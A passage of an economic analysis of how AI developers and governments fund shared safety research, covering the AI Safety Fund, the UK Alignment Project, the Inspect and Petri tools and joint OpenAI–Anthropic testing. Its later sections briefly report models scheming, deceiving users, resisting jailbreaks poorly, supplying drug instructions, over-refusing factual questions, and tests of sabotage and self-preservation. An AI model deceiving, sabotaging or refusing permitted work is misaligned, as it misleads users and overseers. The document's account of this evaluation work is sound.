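Both industries survived their accidents and could prepare for the next one. Macondo caused tens of billions of dollars in economic losses, many times the price of the containment system, but the other oil companies were soon drilling again. If the first major AI accident ruined every developer, as a catastrophe does in Gan's model, everyone would see the value of safety research too late to fund it. Smaller AI incidents might frighten developers into paying in time, but only if the incidents resemble the larger danger closely enough for developers to learn something about it.

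Even after a survivable accident, companies mostly prepare for a repeat of it. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the oil industry built up equipment for dealing with oil on the surface, and 21 years later the responders at Macondo still relied on floating barriers, chemical dispersants and skimmers. Similarly, if an AI model helped somebody carry out a biological attack, developers might quickly pay for better biological tests but still neglect tests of whether a model hides its abilities.

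The oil companies could also specify the equipment they needed by depth, pressure and barrels a day. The Heartbleed flaw was a specific mistake in OpenSSL's code. After an AI accident, however, developers may disagree for months about what went wrong and whether any existing research would have prevented it.

The US government had unusual power over the oil companies because it controls the seabed where they drill, so it could make the whole industry wait until somebody had a credible plan. AI developers don't need a government lease to operate, and a pause in one country could leave developers elsewhere free to continue. The owners of a containment system can also charge each company that uses it, so the first companies to pay can recover some of their money from later users. A developer that publishes a test suite can't do this. In that respect shared AI safety research is closer to OpenSSL,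 which companies could use for years without giving anything. Its donors came forward only when somebody asked each of them for the same modest amount.

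## The AI Safety Fund: a pool that four developers opened together

On 25 October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund with four philanthropic partners: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Together they committed over $10 million, though Packard's share was not yet formal. The companies had launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, three months earlier.

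In the joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), the companies said they would support independent researchers at universities, research institutes and startups. The money was mainly for new evaluations and better red teaming, which means systematically probing a model for dangerous abilities and other flaws. The fund later promised to make the results public, so a developer that gave nothing could use them as freely as the founders.

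Because donors can give a little or a lot to a grant pool, it can open without delay and still be much too small.

### What went in and what came out

The founders did not announce how much each of them gave, but other records show three of the gifts. OpenAI's nonprofit gave $1 million in 2024, according to its tax filing, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave $1 million in 2023, according to its *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions* (2023). Cause IQ's *Meridian Prime*, a charity database entry, lists $1 million from a fund of Eric and Wendy Schmidt to Meridian Prime, the body through which the non-profit Meridian Institute ran the AI Safety Fund.

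The three identical sums suggest that somebody asked each donor for $1 million, much as the Linux Foundation asked technology companies for $100,000 a year. But eight gifts of $1 million would total only $8 million, so at least one donor must have given more. That donor could be OpenAI, since the tax filing covers only the nonprofit. Impala, another charity database, lists Meridian Prime's revenue for the 2024 filing year as $13.1 million, with no funder providing half or more. This suggests that no single donor dominated, but the evidence is weak because an AI system wrote the summary and the revenue may include money for other work.

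The first grants, in April 2024, went to researchers whom the fund had invited to work on evaluations, red teaming and benchmarks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund would pay only for research on models that developers had already deployed. Under this rule, the donors did not have to open unreleased models to outsiders, but a grantee might discover a danger only after the public had access to the model.

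The second round was open to applicants. In December 2024, UC Santa Cruz (2024) told its researchers about calls for projects in biosecurity and cybersecurity. The fund also asked for work on AI agents and synthetic content, and it received over 100 proposals. A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 grantees that had together received more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each. For example, Apollo Research was funded to build monitors that detect scheming by AI models, and Morgan State University to compare how people perform in cybersecurity with and without AI tools.

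The donors had already committed their money, so the year between the call and the announcement doesn't look like strategic waiting. In June 2025 the Meridian Institute announced it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The change probably slowed the process, although some grantees may have received their money long before the Forum named them.

The Forum plans to spend the "remaining funds" on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety and security research. It has announced no new contributions, and nobody appears to have added money to the pool. In August 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still gave the fund's size as $10 million or more and named the same donors, although the founders had said in 2023 that they expected other partners to contribute. The McGovern Foundation's grants for the following year, listed in the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's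 *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024), include no second gift.

Amazon and Meta joined the Forum on 20 May 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, but the fund's page lists neither as a donor. They seem to have given nothing directly, though their membership may help pay for the staff who now run the fund. They can still use the published research, and as members they can exchange information about threats through the Forum.

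### How much each developer gives

The economists Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian published the standard analysis of such pools in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986). In their model, everybody decides at the same moment how much to give. The gifts are in equilibrium if no donor would want to change its gift after seeing the others'. No time passes in this static model, so nobody can gain by waiting.

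Suppose a pool of G million dollars is worth a × ln(G) million dollars to a developer, where ln is the natural logarithm and a measures how much the developer benefits from the research. An extra dollar in the pool is then worth a/G dollars to the developer. This value falls as the pool grows, which makes sense if the best projects get money first. The developer keeps giving as long as an extra dollar is worth more than a dollar to it, so it stops when G = a.

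Suppose there are three developers, X, Y and Z, whose values of a are $10 million, $6 million and $4 million. If X gives $10 million, an extra dollar in the pool is worth only 60 cents to Y and 40 cents to Z, so neither gives anything. No other set of gifts is stable. If Y gave $6 million, for example, X would add $4 million to bring the pool to $10 million. Y's last dollar would then bring it only 60 cents of benefit, so Y would cut its gift. X would make up the difference each time, until it paid for everything.

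An extra dollar is worth 20/G dollars to the three developers together, so the efficient pool is $20 million. Nobody delays, but the pool is only half that size. A second $10 million would be worth $13.9 million to the group but only $6.9 million to X and less to each of the others, so none of them will pay for it alone.

The developers could do better with an agreement, depending on its terms. The table compares two ways of paying for a $20 million pool with the outcome when each developer decides alone. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

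| Arrangement | X, Y and Z give | Pool | Change in net gain for X, Y and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 10, 0, 0 | 10 | None |
| Gifts in proportion to benefit | 10, 6, 4 | 20 | +6.9, −1.8, −1.2 |
| X pays extra | 14, 4, 2 | 20 | +2.9, +0.2, +0.8 |

Y and Z would be better off letting X fund the smaller pool than paying in proportion to benefit, even though proportional payment sounds fair. They would accept proportional shares only if they thought X would otherwise give less, and X has no reason to give less. All three gain if X pays $14 million. Even then, each would prefer to cut its own contribution once the others had paid, so the agreement has to be binding.

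The model predicts a single donor here because a developer's wealth makes no difference. In Bergstrom, Blume and Varian's model, donors also feel the loss of each dollar more as they give more. Several parties may then give, and if they all have the same preferences, each donor gives everything it has above a common threshold, so a richer donor gives much more. This doesn't fit the known gifts very well, since a foundation and the nonprofit of a leading AI developer gave the same amount. A gift of $1 million is also too small to affect what Google or Microsoft can spend on anything else.

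### Why the companies gave together

In both models one party usually pays for everything, so neither predicts that four developers will found a pool together. The date of the announcement is less informative. Suppose the research was worth $30 million to each of the four and cost $10 million, and that they could have paid for it from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. At a 10 percent discount rate, the symmetric war of attrition gives about a one in five chance that somebody would have paid by October 2023, when the fund was announced, so it came fairly early but not surprisingly so.

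The static model does allow joint founding if the largest beneficiaries are exactly alike. If *a* were $10 million for each of the four companies, they could split a $10 million pool in any way, including $2.5 million each. The efficient pool would be $40 million. But if *a* were $10.1 million for one company, that company would pay for everything. This makes the model a fragile explanation for what four quite different companies did.

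Political pressure seems more plausible. In July 2023 the four signed voluntary commitments at the White House, which included helping outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* called the fund an important part of fulfilling that promise. The four companies announced the fund a week before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. A gift from Google could not fulfil OpenAI's promise, so each company had a reason to put its own name on the fund. However, Amazon and Meta had signed the same commitments and were not among the founders, so the promise can't be the whole explanation.

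Reputation would also give each donor a private return, and a company may get most of the credit for a fairly small gift. Suppose the publicity from giving at least $1 million is worth $700,000 each to Y and Z. Together with the benefit of the extra research, that is enough to make each of them give $1 million. But if X cares only about the total, it cuts its gift to $8 million, so the pool has three donors and still holds only $10 million. A long list of donors is therefore poor evidence that a pool is large enough. For the same reason, philanthropic gifts to the fund may have replaced some of the companies' money. Reputation could also explain why nobody has refilled the pool, since a second gift to an existing fund attracts less publicity than the launch.

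The companies may also have matched each other's donations, each giving on condition that the others did. Matching makes donating more attractive because one company's dollar brings in several more, and the Forum was an obvious place to arrange it. The equal gifts are consistent with matching, but only one of the three known gifts came from a developer, so we can't tell whether Anthropic, Google and Microsoft gave equal amounts. Successful matching should also have produced a bigger pool, or at least a second round of contributions.

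Pressure and reputation probably explain most of the launch. The static model fits what happened afterwards somewhat better, since the pool stayed small and two large new members apparently added nothing. But a donor could also reasonably have wanted to see the existing money spent before giving more, since the fund still had money left two years after the launch and its administrator had closed.

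### The pool compared with its donors' resources

The fund was tiny relative to the companies behind it. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $307 billion in 2023, which equals the whole pool every 17 minutes. OpenAI's nonprofit gave the fund $1 million in 2024 and made no larger grant that year. In October 2025, OpenAI valued the nonprofit's stake in the company at $130 billion (Fortune, 2026), or 130,000 times that grant. The nonprofit's grants to local communities in 2025 were about four times the size of the pool, based on Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

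These comparisons show that the donors could have given more, but whether they should have depends on how much good research the money could buy. The second round is better evidence of that. If the other applicants each wanted about as much as a winner got, funding all the proposals would have cost at least $45 million. Many were probably not worth funding, and Favaloro's remark about the shortage of excellent projects is a reason for caution. Still, if a third of the proposals had been good enough, the fund would have needed about $10 million more for that round alone. Other funders certainly found more to pay for. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* puts its spending on better benchmarks for AI agents at roughly $25 million.

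The companies could reply that most of their safety spending is internal. Thirty researchers at $500,000 each in pay and computing would cost $15 million a year, more than the companies and their partners are known to have put into the fund in three years. OpenAI's nonprofit also gave about $4.9 million directly to 13 universities and research groups in 2024, nearly five times its gift to the fund. It made these grants under the name Superalignment, OpenAI's term for work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Giving directly let OpenAI choose the topics and researchers itself instead of sharing the decision with three rivals.

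This is a good reply to the charge that developers neglect safety. It is less convincing for shared safety research, because internal work helps rivals only if the company publishes it. It also doesn't cover independent testing, which a developer can't get from its own staff. Independent testing was the fund's main purpose, and the four companies and their partners are known to have put little more than $10 million into the fund since 2023.

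## The Alignment Project: a government fund that developers joined at different times

The British government's AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, tests advanced models and studies their dangers. In July 2025 it set up a larger fund, the Alignment Project, to pay outside researchers for work on aligning and controlling AI systems. Governments, philanthropies, investors and companies contributed. The founders of the AI Safety Fund had announced their gifts on the same day. Anthropic joined the Alignment Project at its launch, but OpenAI joined almost seven months later, when it could see that others had already paid.

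### Who paid, and for what

The project started with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, were among the first backers. Others included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and two British public research funders, one of them the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

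In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and four other backers brought the fund's total to £27 million. OpenAI's £5.6 million was almost half of the new money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no figure for Microsoft.

| Company | Joined | Known contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Amount unpublished |
| Amazon | July 2025 | Up to £5m in cloud credits |
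| OpenAI | February 2026 | £5.6m |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Amount unpublished |
| Google, Meta, xAI | Not among the backers | None |

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would provide computing power, as Amazon did, so its contribution may not have been cash. The government's announcements don't give the state's own share. If the £15 million included Amazon's credits, the other founding backers together may have put in only about £10 million.

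The backers did not pool all their money, and the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* lets each funder score applications by its own criteria and set its own terms. CIFAR, for example, committed $1 million and funded four Canadian projects (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). OpenAI left the choice of projects to the existing selection process. It granted $7.5 million, compared with the $1 million its nonprofit gave the AI Safety Fund in 2024.

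Researchers wanted far more money than the project had. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are studying how rules and incentives could help keep AI systems under control.

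If the whole £27 million went to those 60 projects, they received £450,000 each on average. The original £15 million would have paid for about 33 of them, so the later backers may have paid for nearly half. Funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost about £18 million more, though the reviewers probably thought some weren't good enough.

In February the AI Security Institute said applications for the next round would open in the summer. It now says in *The Alignment Project* that applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason and has not announced the size or backers of a second round. The first round awarded the full £27 million, so another would need new money.

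### Paying in instalments

Neither the basic war of attrition nor the static model covers parties that pay a little, watch what the others do and then decide whether to pay more.

*Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991) studies partners who take turns contributing to a project. They can't get their money back or bind themselves to pay later. Suppose the project costs £12 million and is worth £8 million to each of two partners, A and B, but only once it is complete. Suppose also that each extra £1 million is no harder to pay than the last.

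If A starts by paying £5 million, the remaining £7 million is less than the project is worth to either A or B. A can't recover its first payment, so B can wait as long as A can before paying the rest. From that point, A can expect to gain at most £1 million, which is what it would gain by paying the remaining £7 million itself. This is less than the £5 million it would already have spent, so A never starts. B reasons in the same way, and the project fails although it would be worth £4 million more than it costs.

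Conditional pledges avoid this problem. Each partner could promise £6 million, payable only if the promises cover the whole cost. Neither could then lose money on an unfinished project, and Admati and Perry find that the outcome is efficient.

Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews reached a more hopeful result about instalments in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (2000). In their model, everybody can contribute in every period and see the total so far. Small payments can complete a project because each party expects the others to stop if it stops.

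For example, suppose a research programme needs £12 million to produce a method that developers can use in their products. Every £1 million spent is worth £0.7 million to each of two developers, even if the programme falls short, because the partial results are useful. Reaching £12 million is worth an extra £1 million to each. (We ignore discounting here.)

If the developers can pay only once, neither pays. A developer that paid half the cost would spend £6 million and get back £4.2 million from that spending. The £1 million it would gain from completing the programme would not cover the £1.8 million loss.

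Now suppose each developer can pay £3 million this year and £3 million next year. Next year's payment would leave a developer £0.9 million worse off, but if both pay, the programme is completed, which is worth £1 million to each. Each therefore pays next year if it expects the other to pay.

Paying this year also loses a developer £0.9 million. But if either developer withholds its payment, the programme will still be £9 million short next year. Neither would then pay, because covering half of the shortfall would lose each developer £1.35 million for a gain of £1 million. The developer that withheld its payment would miss next year's net gain of £2.2 million. Each developer therefore pays in both years if it expects the other to do the same, and each ends up £3.4 million ahead.

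This depends on the extra £1 million for completion. Without it, neither developer would pay next year, so neither would have a reason to keep the other paying this year. Instalments make cooperation possible here, but even with the extra £1 million, both developers may pay nothing if each expects the other never to pay.

Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007) tested the theory in an experiment. People did contribute more when they could give over several rounds, but the increase did not depend much on whether completing the project brought an extra benefit. Nor did it depend much on whether participants could respond to what others in their group had given. Instalments may therefore help for reasons that the theory leaves out.

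The Alignment Project seems a poor example of the Marx and Matthews model. It has no obvious threshold, since the sixtieth research project probably adds about as much as the fifty-ninth. The institute does publish the total, which is the information the parties need in the model. But no developer is known to have contributed twice, and the theory is about payments that induce further payments. The institute pays its researchers monthly, after they report on their progress, but this gives the backers no leverage over one another.

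### Why OpenAI joined seven months after Anthropic

OpenAI may have waited to see whether others would pay for the research. It was already working with the British government when the project began. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports that the two signed a strategic agreement that same month that included alignment research. OpenAI probably knew about the fund.

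But OpenAI gave about a fifth of the final total after the first backers had paid £15 million. A company that waits to avoid paying should keep its money once somebody else has paid. In the basic war of attrition, the first backers' payment would have ended the game. In the static model, it would have reduced OpenAI's gift, perhaps to zero.

OpenAI might also have waited to see how many good projects the others would leave unfunded. This fits its own explanation better. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI said its grant would increase the number of "already-vetted" projects the fund could support in the current round. It also mentioned the institute's existing grantmaking process and large pool of expert-reviewed proposals.

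Those proposals did not exist in July. The first applications were due on 10 September and full applications on 15 October, and the institute planned to make its decisions between 5 and 19 November. A company that wanted to fund vetted projects had little to pay for until the autumn. If the institute kept to its timetable, that leaves only about three months of the delay to explain. Three months seems normal for a grant of this size, especially since OpenAI used another organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, to help administer it.

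The other new backers are also evidence of ordinary recruitment. The Australian government's AI safety institute and several philanthropic and investment funds joined in the same announcement as OpenAI, and they don't compete with Anthropic. The British government had invited new partners at the launch. It announced this group at the end of an AI summit in India, where ministers probably wanted good news, so OpenAI may have agreed to pay some time earlier.

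The form of the contributions may also matter. If Anthropic gave mainly computing power, it may have been able to join more quickly than a company that needed approval for a cash grant.

Budgeting and recruitment therefore seem more likely explanations for the delay than a war of attrition. We can't decide between them from its length, since a war of attrition over research that soon goes out of date could also last a few months. It would be much more useful to know when the institute first asked OpenAI for money and what OpenAI replied. OpenAI was waiting strategically if it declined in July because it wanted to see who else would pay, but not if the institute first asked in November, with a list of projects it couldn't afford.

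Drafts of the grant agreement could also show whether OpenAI reduced its offer as other backers came in, or made it conditional on a contribution from Microsoft. The institute belongs to a government department, so a freedom-of-information request might produce some of these records, although officials could withhold anything commercially sensitive.

### The developers that stayed out

Google helped found the AI Safety Fund but does not back the Alignment Project. However, the AI Security Institute has expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind, and Sydney Levine, a research scientist at the company, advises the Alignment Project.

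Google DeepMind also helped to start a separate fund. *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (Google DeepMind, 2026) says that the company and its partners will provide up to $10 million for research into what happens when large numbers of AI agents interact. The partners include Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, which also back the Alignment Project. Google may prefer to choose the research topic itself. A company that expects its products to depend on AI agents gets a larger private return from this research than from a general alignment fund.

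Meta and xAI are not listed as donors to either the Alignment Project or the AI Safety Fund. We would expect this of stubborn types, but the two companies may also prefer to spend on in-house research. They can still benefit from the Alignment Project if its researchers publish their results, and the institute considers applicants' plans for sharing their findings when it chooses projects.

### The government as first payer

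The institute's most important contribution may have been its staff. Before OpenAI could pay for vetted projects, the staff had to read more than 800 applications, help shortlisted researchers improve their proposals and arrange expert reviews. A new private fund would probably have found this difficult, because so few people work as AI safety grantmakers. A company that joined later could use the institute's process without building its own.

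Public money can also make private contributions worthwhile. In the £12 million example, neither developer pays if they have only one chance. The table shows how this changes when the government pays part of the cost first.

| Government pays | Amount left | What the two developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £12m | Neither pays |
| £6m | £6m | Each pays £3m if it expects the other to do so |
| £9m | £3m | Either would pay the full £3m, but each would rather the other did |
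| £12m | Nothing | Neither needs to pay |

With £6 million left to fund, neither developer would complete the programme alone, but each would be willing to pay half. With only £3 million left, either developer could pay the full amount and gain £0.1 million, but it would gain £3.1 million if the other paid. If they can choose when to pay, they are in a war of attrition. By reducing the amount left to fund, a larger government contribution can therefore create a reason to wait that a smaller one would not.

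Government money may also replace company money. In the earlier static example, developer X gave $10 million. If the government gave $6 million, X would cut its own gift to $4 million, and the pool would be no larger.

Government money doesn't seem to have completely crowded out other funding, since companies and others added £12 million after the launch. But some of them might have given more without the government. Britain was also paying for similar research through ARIA. Transformer points out that ARIA had already announced Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme almost four times the size of the Alignment Project at its launch. If developers expect the state to fund alignment research anyway, they have less reason to fund it themselves.

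It would help to know how much of the £27 million came from the British government and whether that amount changed when OpenAI joined. OpenAI's money probably paid for additional projects if the government kept its contribution the same, but if the government reduced it, some of OpenAI's money only replaced public funding.

Companies may also contribute because they want good relations with a government that could regulate them or buy their products. The British government has since received a much larger offer for another safety project. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic would together provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity lab. The government also planned a £165 million biosecurity initiative, with £100 million of public money, according to EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million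 AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget*.

The companies' offer is worth up to 35 times OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project, so they could have given more to alignment research than they had. But the "resources" may include computing power or access to their models, which would probably cost them much less than giving the same amount in cash.

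## Evaluation tools and tests that one developer gives to the others

Some shared safety goods came from a single provider that didn't first ask others to pay. In May 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free framework for testing AI models. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that checks models for behaviour such as deception. Developers have also traded services by testing each other's models and warning each other about attacks. Little of this looks like a war of attrition, probably because the providers also benefited.

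### Inspect and Petri

To test a model, researchers need a set of tasks, a program that gives the tasks to the model and a way to score the answers. The documentation for UK AISI's *Inspect* framework describes standard parts for each. A researcher can run the same test on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI or Mistral with little extra work. According to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025), J.J. Allaire, who founded the software company RStudio, developed Inspect during a sabbatical at the institute. Before the end of 2024, UK AISI reported that more than 50 contributors had added to it, including frontier developers. Their code contributions don't appear in any list of donors.

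Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, had built its own framework without waiting for somebody else to do it, and had run tens of thousands of samples on it. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that it switched to Inspect after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicating work. So Apollo found a shared framework better value than the one it had already paid for.

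Petri has the narrower purpose of testing a researcher's idea about a model. The researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, such as one where the model comes across private information that could clear somebody of wrongdoing. An "auditor" model then plays the people and software in that situation over a long conversation with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcript. Anthropic says the hands-on work takes only minutes.

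Anthropic built Petri on top of Inspect, according to AlternativeTo's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source AI safety audit tool* (2025). The British government had funded Inspect through its AI Security Institute, so public spending made Anthropic's contribution cheaper instead of crowding it out. Anthropic reports that the institute then made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

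OpenAI released a general testing framework, called Evals, in March 2023. It also publishes its models' scores on some of its safety tests, but scores are less useful to a rival than a program it can run.

### Who pays for the upkeep

Someone has to repair a free tool when models and other software change. The best cost figures come from Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made tests that run on Inspect. The institute launched it in November 2024 with Canada's Vector Institute and the British organisation Arcadia Impact. In a funding request, Arcadia Impact reported that the library had more than 90 tests by September 2025 and its users included the British and American governments' testing institutes. Arcadia valued all its work up to then at about £110,000.

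The British institute's contract for the next three months was worth £53,000. Arcadia had asked for funding for the equivalent of three full-time staff and got enough for 1.2. It expected to have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed just to answer users promptly. Some users didn't trust the tests and ran their own quality checks, so several organisations were paying for the same work.

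Arcadia asked for $50,000 on Manifund, a website where individuals give out grants from budgets that others provide. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave $10,000 "as a sign of my support" and thought a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the last $20,000 and agreed that a larger funder should take over.

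With the extra $50,000, the library would cost about £90,000 for three months, or nearly half a million dollars a year. That is about what one safety researcher might cost a frontier developer in pay and computing power. Arcadia mentions the British government, itself and individual grantmakers as payers, but no frontier developer. Several people gave a little quickly and hoped somebody richer would pay the rest, which looks more like ordinary free riding than a war of attrition. The developers may also get little direct benefit from the library, because they have their own tests.

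Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the *Inspect Evals* library and accepts code only from contributors it has approved. Some of the funding for Inspect itself is short-term. One programmer worked on it full-time for a month with a grant, then asked for another $10,000 on Manifund to continue until long-term funding arrived.

Anthropic handed control of Petri, its AI test tool, to Meridian Labs in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Meridian Labs is a non-profit that works on AI evaluation, and is separate from the Meridian Institute, which ran the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention any money for upkeep. If Anthropic provided none, it paid to develop Petri but left someone else to pay for maintaining it.

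| Tool | Release | First provider | Maintainer in 2026 | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | May 2024 | British government | UK institute, with Meridian Labs | Not public |
| Inspect Evals | November 2024 | British government and partners | Generality Labs | About £110,000 by September 2025 |
| Petri | October 2025 | Anthropic | Meridian Labs | Not public |

Petri was probably cheap to develop by a frontier developer's standards, because it came out of the Anthropic Fellows programme and MATS, a training programme for safety researchers.

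### Private returns and rivalry in the model

Two additions to the basic war of attrition matter for a company deciding whether to release a tool. A private return, p, lowers the provider's cost from c to c − p. Competition lowers the tool's value, because a rival whose models become safer may win customers. Suppose each developer loses d in this way once both have the tool, whoever paid for it. The tool is then worth only v − d to each of them, and the indifference rate is

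h = r(v − d − c + p)/(c − p)

The table uses the earlier example of two identical developers, with v = $300 million, c = $100 million and r = 10 percent.

| Private return, p | Loss to competition, d | Indifference rate (per year) | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.2 | 2.5 years |
| $80m | None | 1.4 | About 4 months |
| None | $150m | 0.05 | 10 years |
| $80m | $150m | 0.65 | About 9 months |

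A private return is powerful because it gives a developer more to lose and much less to gain by waiting. With a return of $80 million, the developer's net gain rises from $200 million to $280 million, and it saves only $20 million if its rival pays.

Competition reduces the net gain but leaves the saving from waiting at $100 million. If d were more than $200 million, neither developer would ever pay. The wait is even longer if only the provider bears a loss, for example because the suite reveals how the provider trains its models. A $150 million loss to the provider alone is a negative private return and would raise the mean delay to 25 years.

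These delays arise when whoever builds the suite has to share it. If developers can keep it to themselves, each gains $200 million by building its own copy, whatever the other does, so both build one immediately. Each ends up with $50 million, because the other's copy costs it $150 million in lost business. Each would expect the same amount from the war of attrition with its ten-year wait, but here the waste comes from building an unnecessary second suite instead of from the delay.

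Keeping an evaluation suite secret therefore protects a developer only if its rival can't or won't build a copy. If the rival will have a suite anyway, the developer loses nothing more by publishing its own, and may get some credit for it.

Anthropic seems to have got a large private return from Petri and lost little competitive advantage by sharing it. It needed the tool for its own models and has used it on every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It had also used Petri on Claude 4 and in its work with OpenAI before releasing it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. Anthropic had therefore already paid most of the cost, and tidying and publishing the code cost much less. Other frontier developers could presumably have built something similar.

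Anthropic also gets publicity from Petri. *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic's January announcement of an update, compares models from several companies on 181 test situations. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, while xAI's Grok 4 deceived users unusually often. Anthropic had models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judge every conversation, which makes the comparison more believable, but it still chose the situations and the scoring. It gave this kind of concern as its reason for handing Petri over to Meridian Labs. It hoped the rest of the industry would then see Petri's results as neutral, which would also make good scores help Anthropic's publicity more.

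The update also invited outsiders to contribute new test situations. If they do, Anthropic gets better tests of Claude for free.

None of this rules out a war of attrition over Petri. A tool that costs $1 million and is worth $10 million to each of two developers would arrive in less than seven months on average, so a cheap tool should come quickly even without a private return. But Anthropic would have needed Petri even if OpenAI had been about to release a similar tool, because Anthropic had new models to test before then.

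### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. This was a trade, unlike the release of a free tool. Each company paid its own staff to look for faults in a competitor's product and got the same service in return. They ran the tests at the same time, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, so neither had to go first and hope the other would follow.

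OpenAI (2025) describes its half of the exercise in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. It tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI reached the Claude models through the interface that paying customers use, though both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

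| What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Following the operator's instructions when a user tries to override them | Claude did slightly better than o3 and clearly better than the others |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks that get around a model's safeguards | Claude did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding made-up facts | Claude refused up to 70 percent of the questions; o3 and o4-mini refused less and made up more |
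| Avoiding scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best |

Anthropic's tests covered misuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no severe misalignment in any model. OpenAI's o3 again did best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily, sometimes giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

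The comparisons are rough. Each company knew its own models much better than the other's, and OpenAI had designed some of its tests around weaknesses in its own models, so Claude's good scores on those are less impressive than they look. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out. Still, OpenAI learned something it might not have studied on its own, because some of Anthropic's tests covered situations outside OpenAI's usual research, such as whistleblowing.

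The exercise seems to have taken little effort. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run with small adjustments, and thought shared software and standards would make the next round easier. It said the British and American government institutes were especially useful for this, so their free tools could make future exchanges between developers easier.

Commercial rivalry interfered with the joint testing. Around the same time, Anthropic restricted OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but allowed limited access for the safety tests, according to SQ Magazine. Researchers at both companies still wanted to continue. iAfrica reported that Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini hoped joint testing would become a regular practice, and that both companies hoped Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta would do something similar.

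### The second deal

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a more formal agreement to test each other's models, but it failed. In September, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed the talks. A Chinese summary, Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the proposed terms, which would have been legally binding. Each company would have had access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

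OpenAI and Anthropic reached the contract stage of a deal to test each other's models, then abandoned it for unknown reasons, according to a second-hand account in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). Ehsan suggests three obstacles. A tester would learn where a competitor's model breaks, which is normally a trade secret. It could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. And if a company released a model after a rival had warned it in writing, the warning could be used against it in court. Elon Musk said that "the liability in that case would be enormous."

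Distillation is the least convincing of these. The deal covered only models that the companies already sold, so anyone willing to break the rules could collect their answers as a customer. Trade secrets matter more if testers get relaxed safeguards, as they did in 2025. Liability seems the best explanation for why lawyers in particular might object, because a company that hasn't been warned has no warning on file that could be used against it. Liability therefore gives a developer another reason to avoid information, besides the strategic one in Morath's model. But all of this is speculation about a contract that neither company has explained, and the two had managed without a binding agreement the year before.

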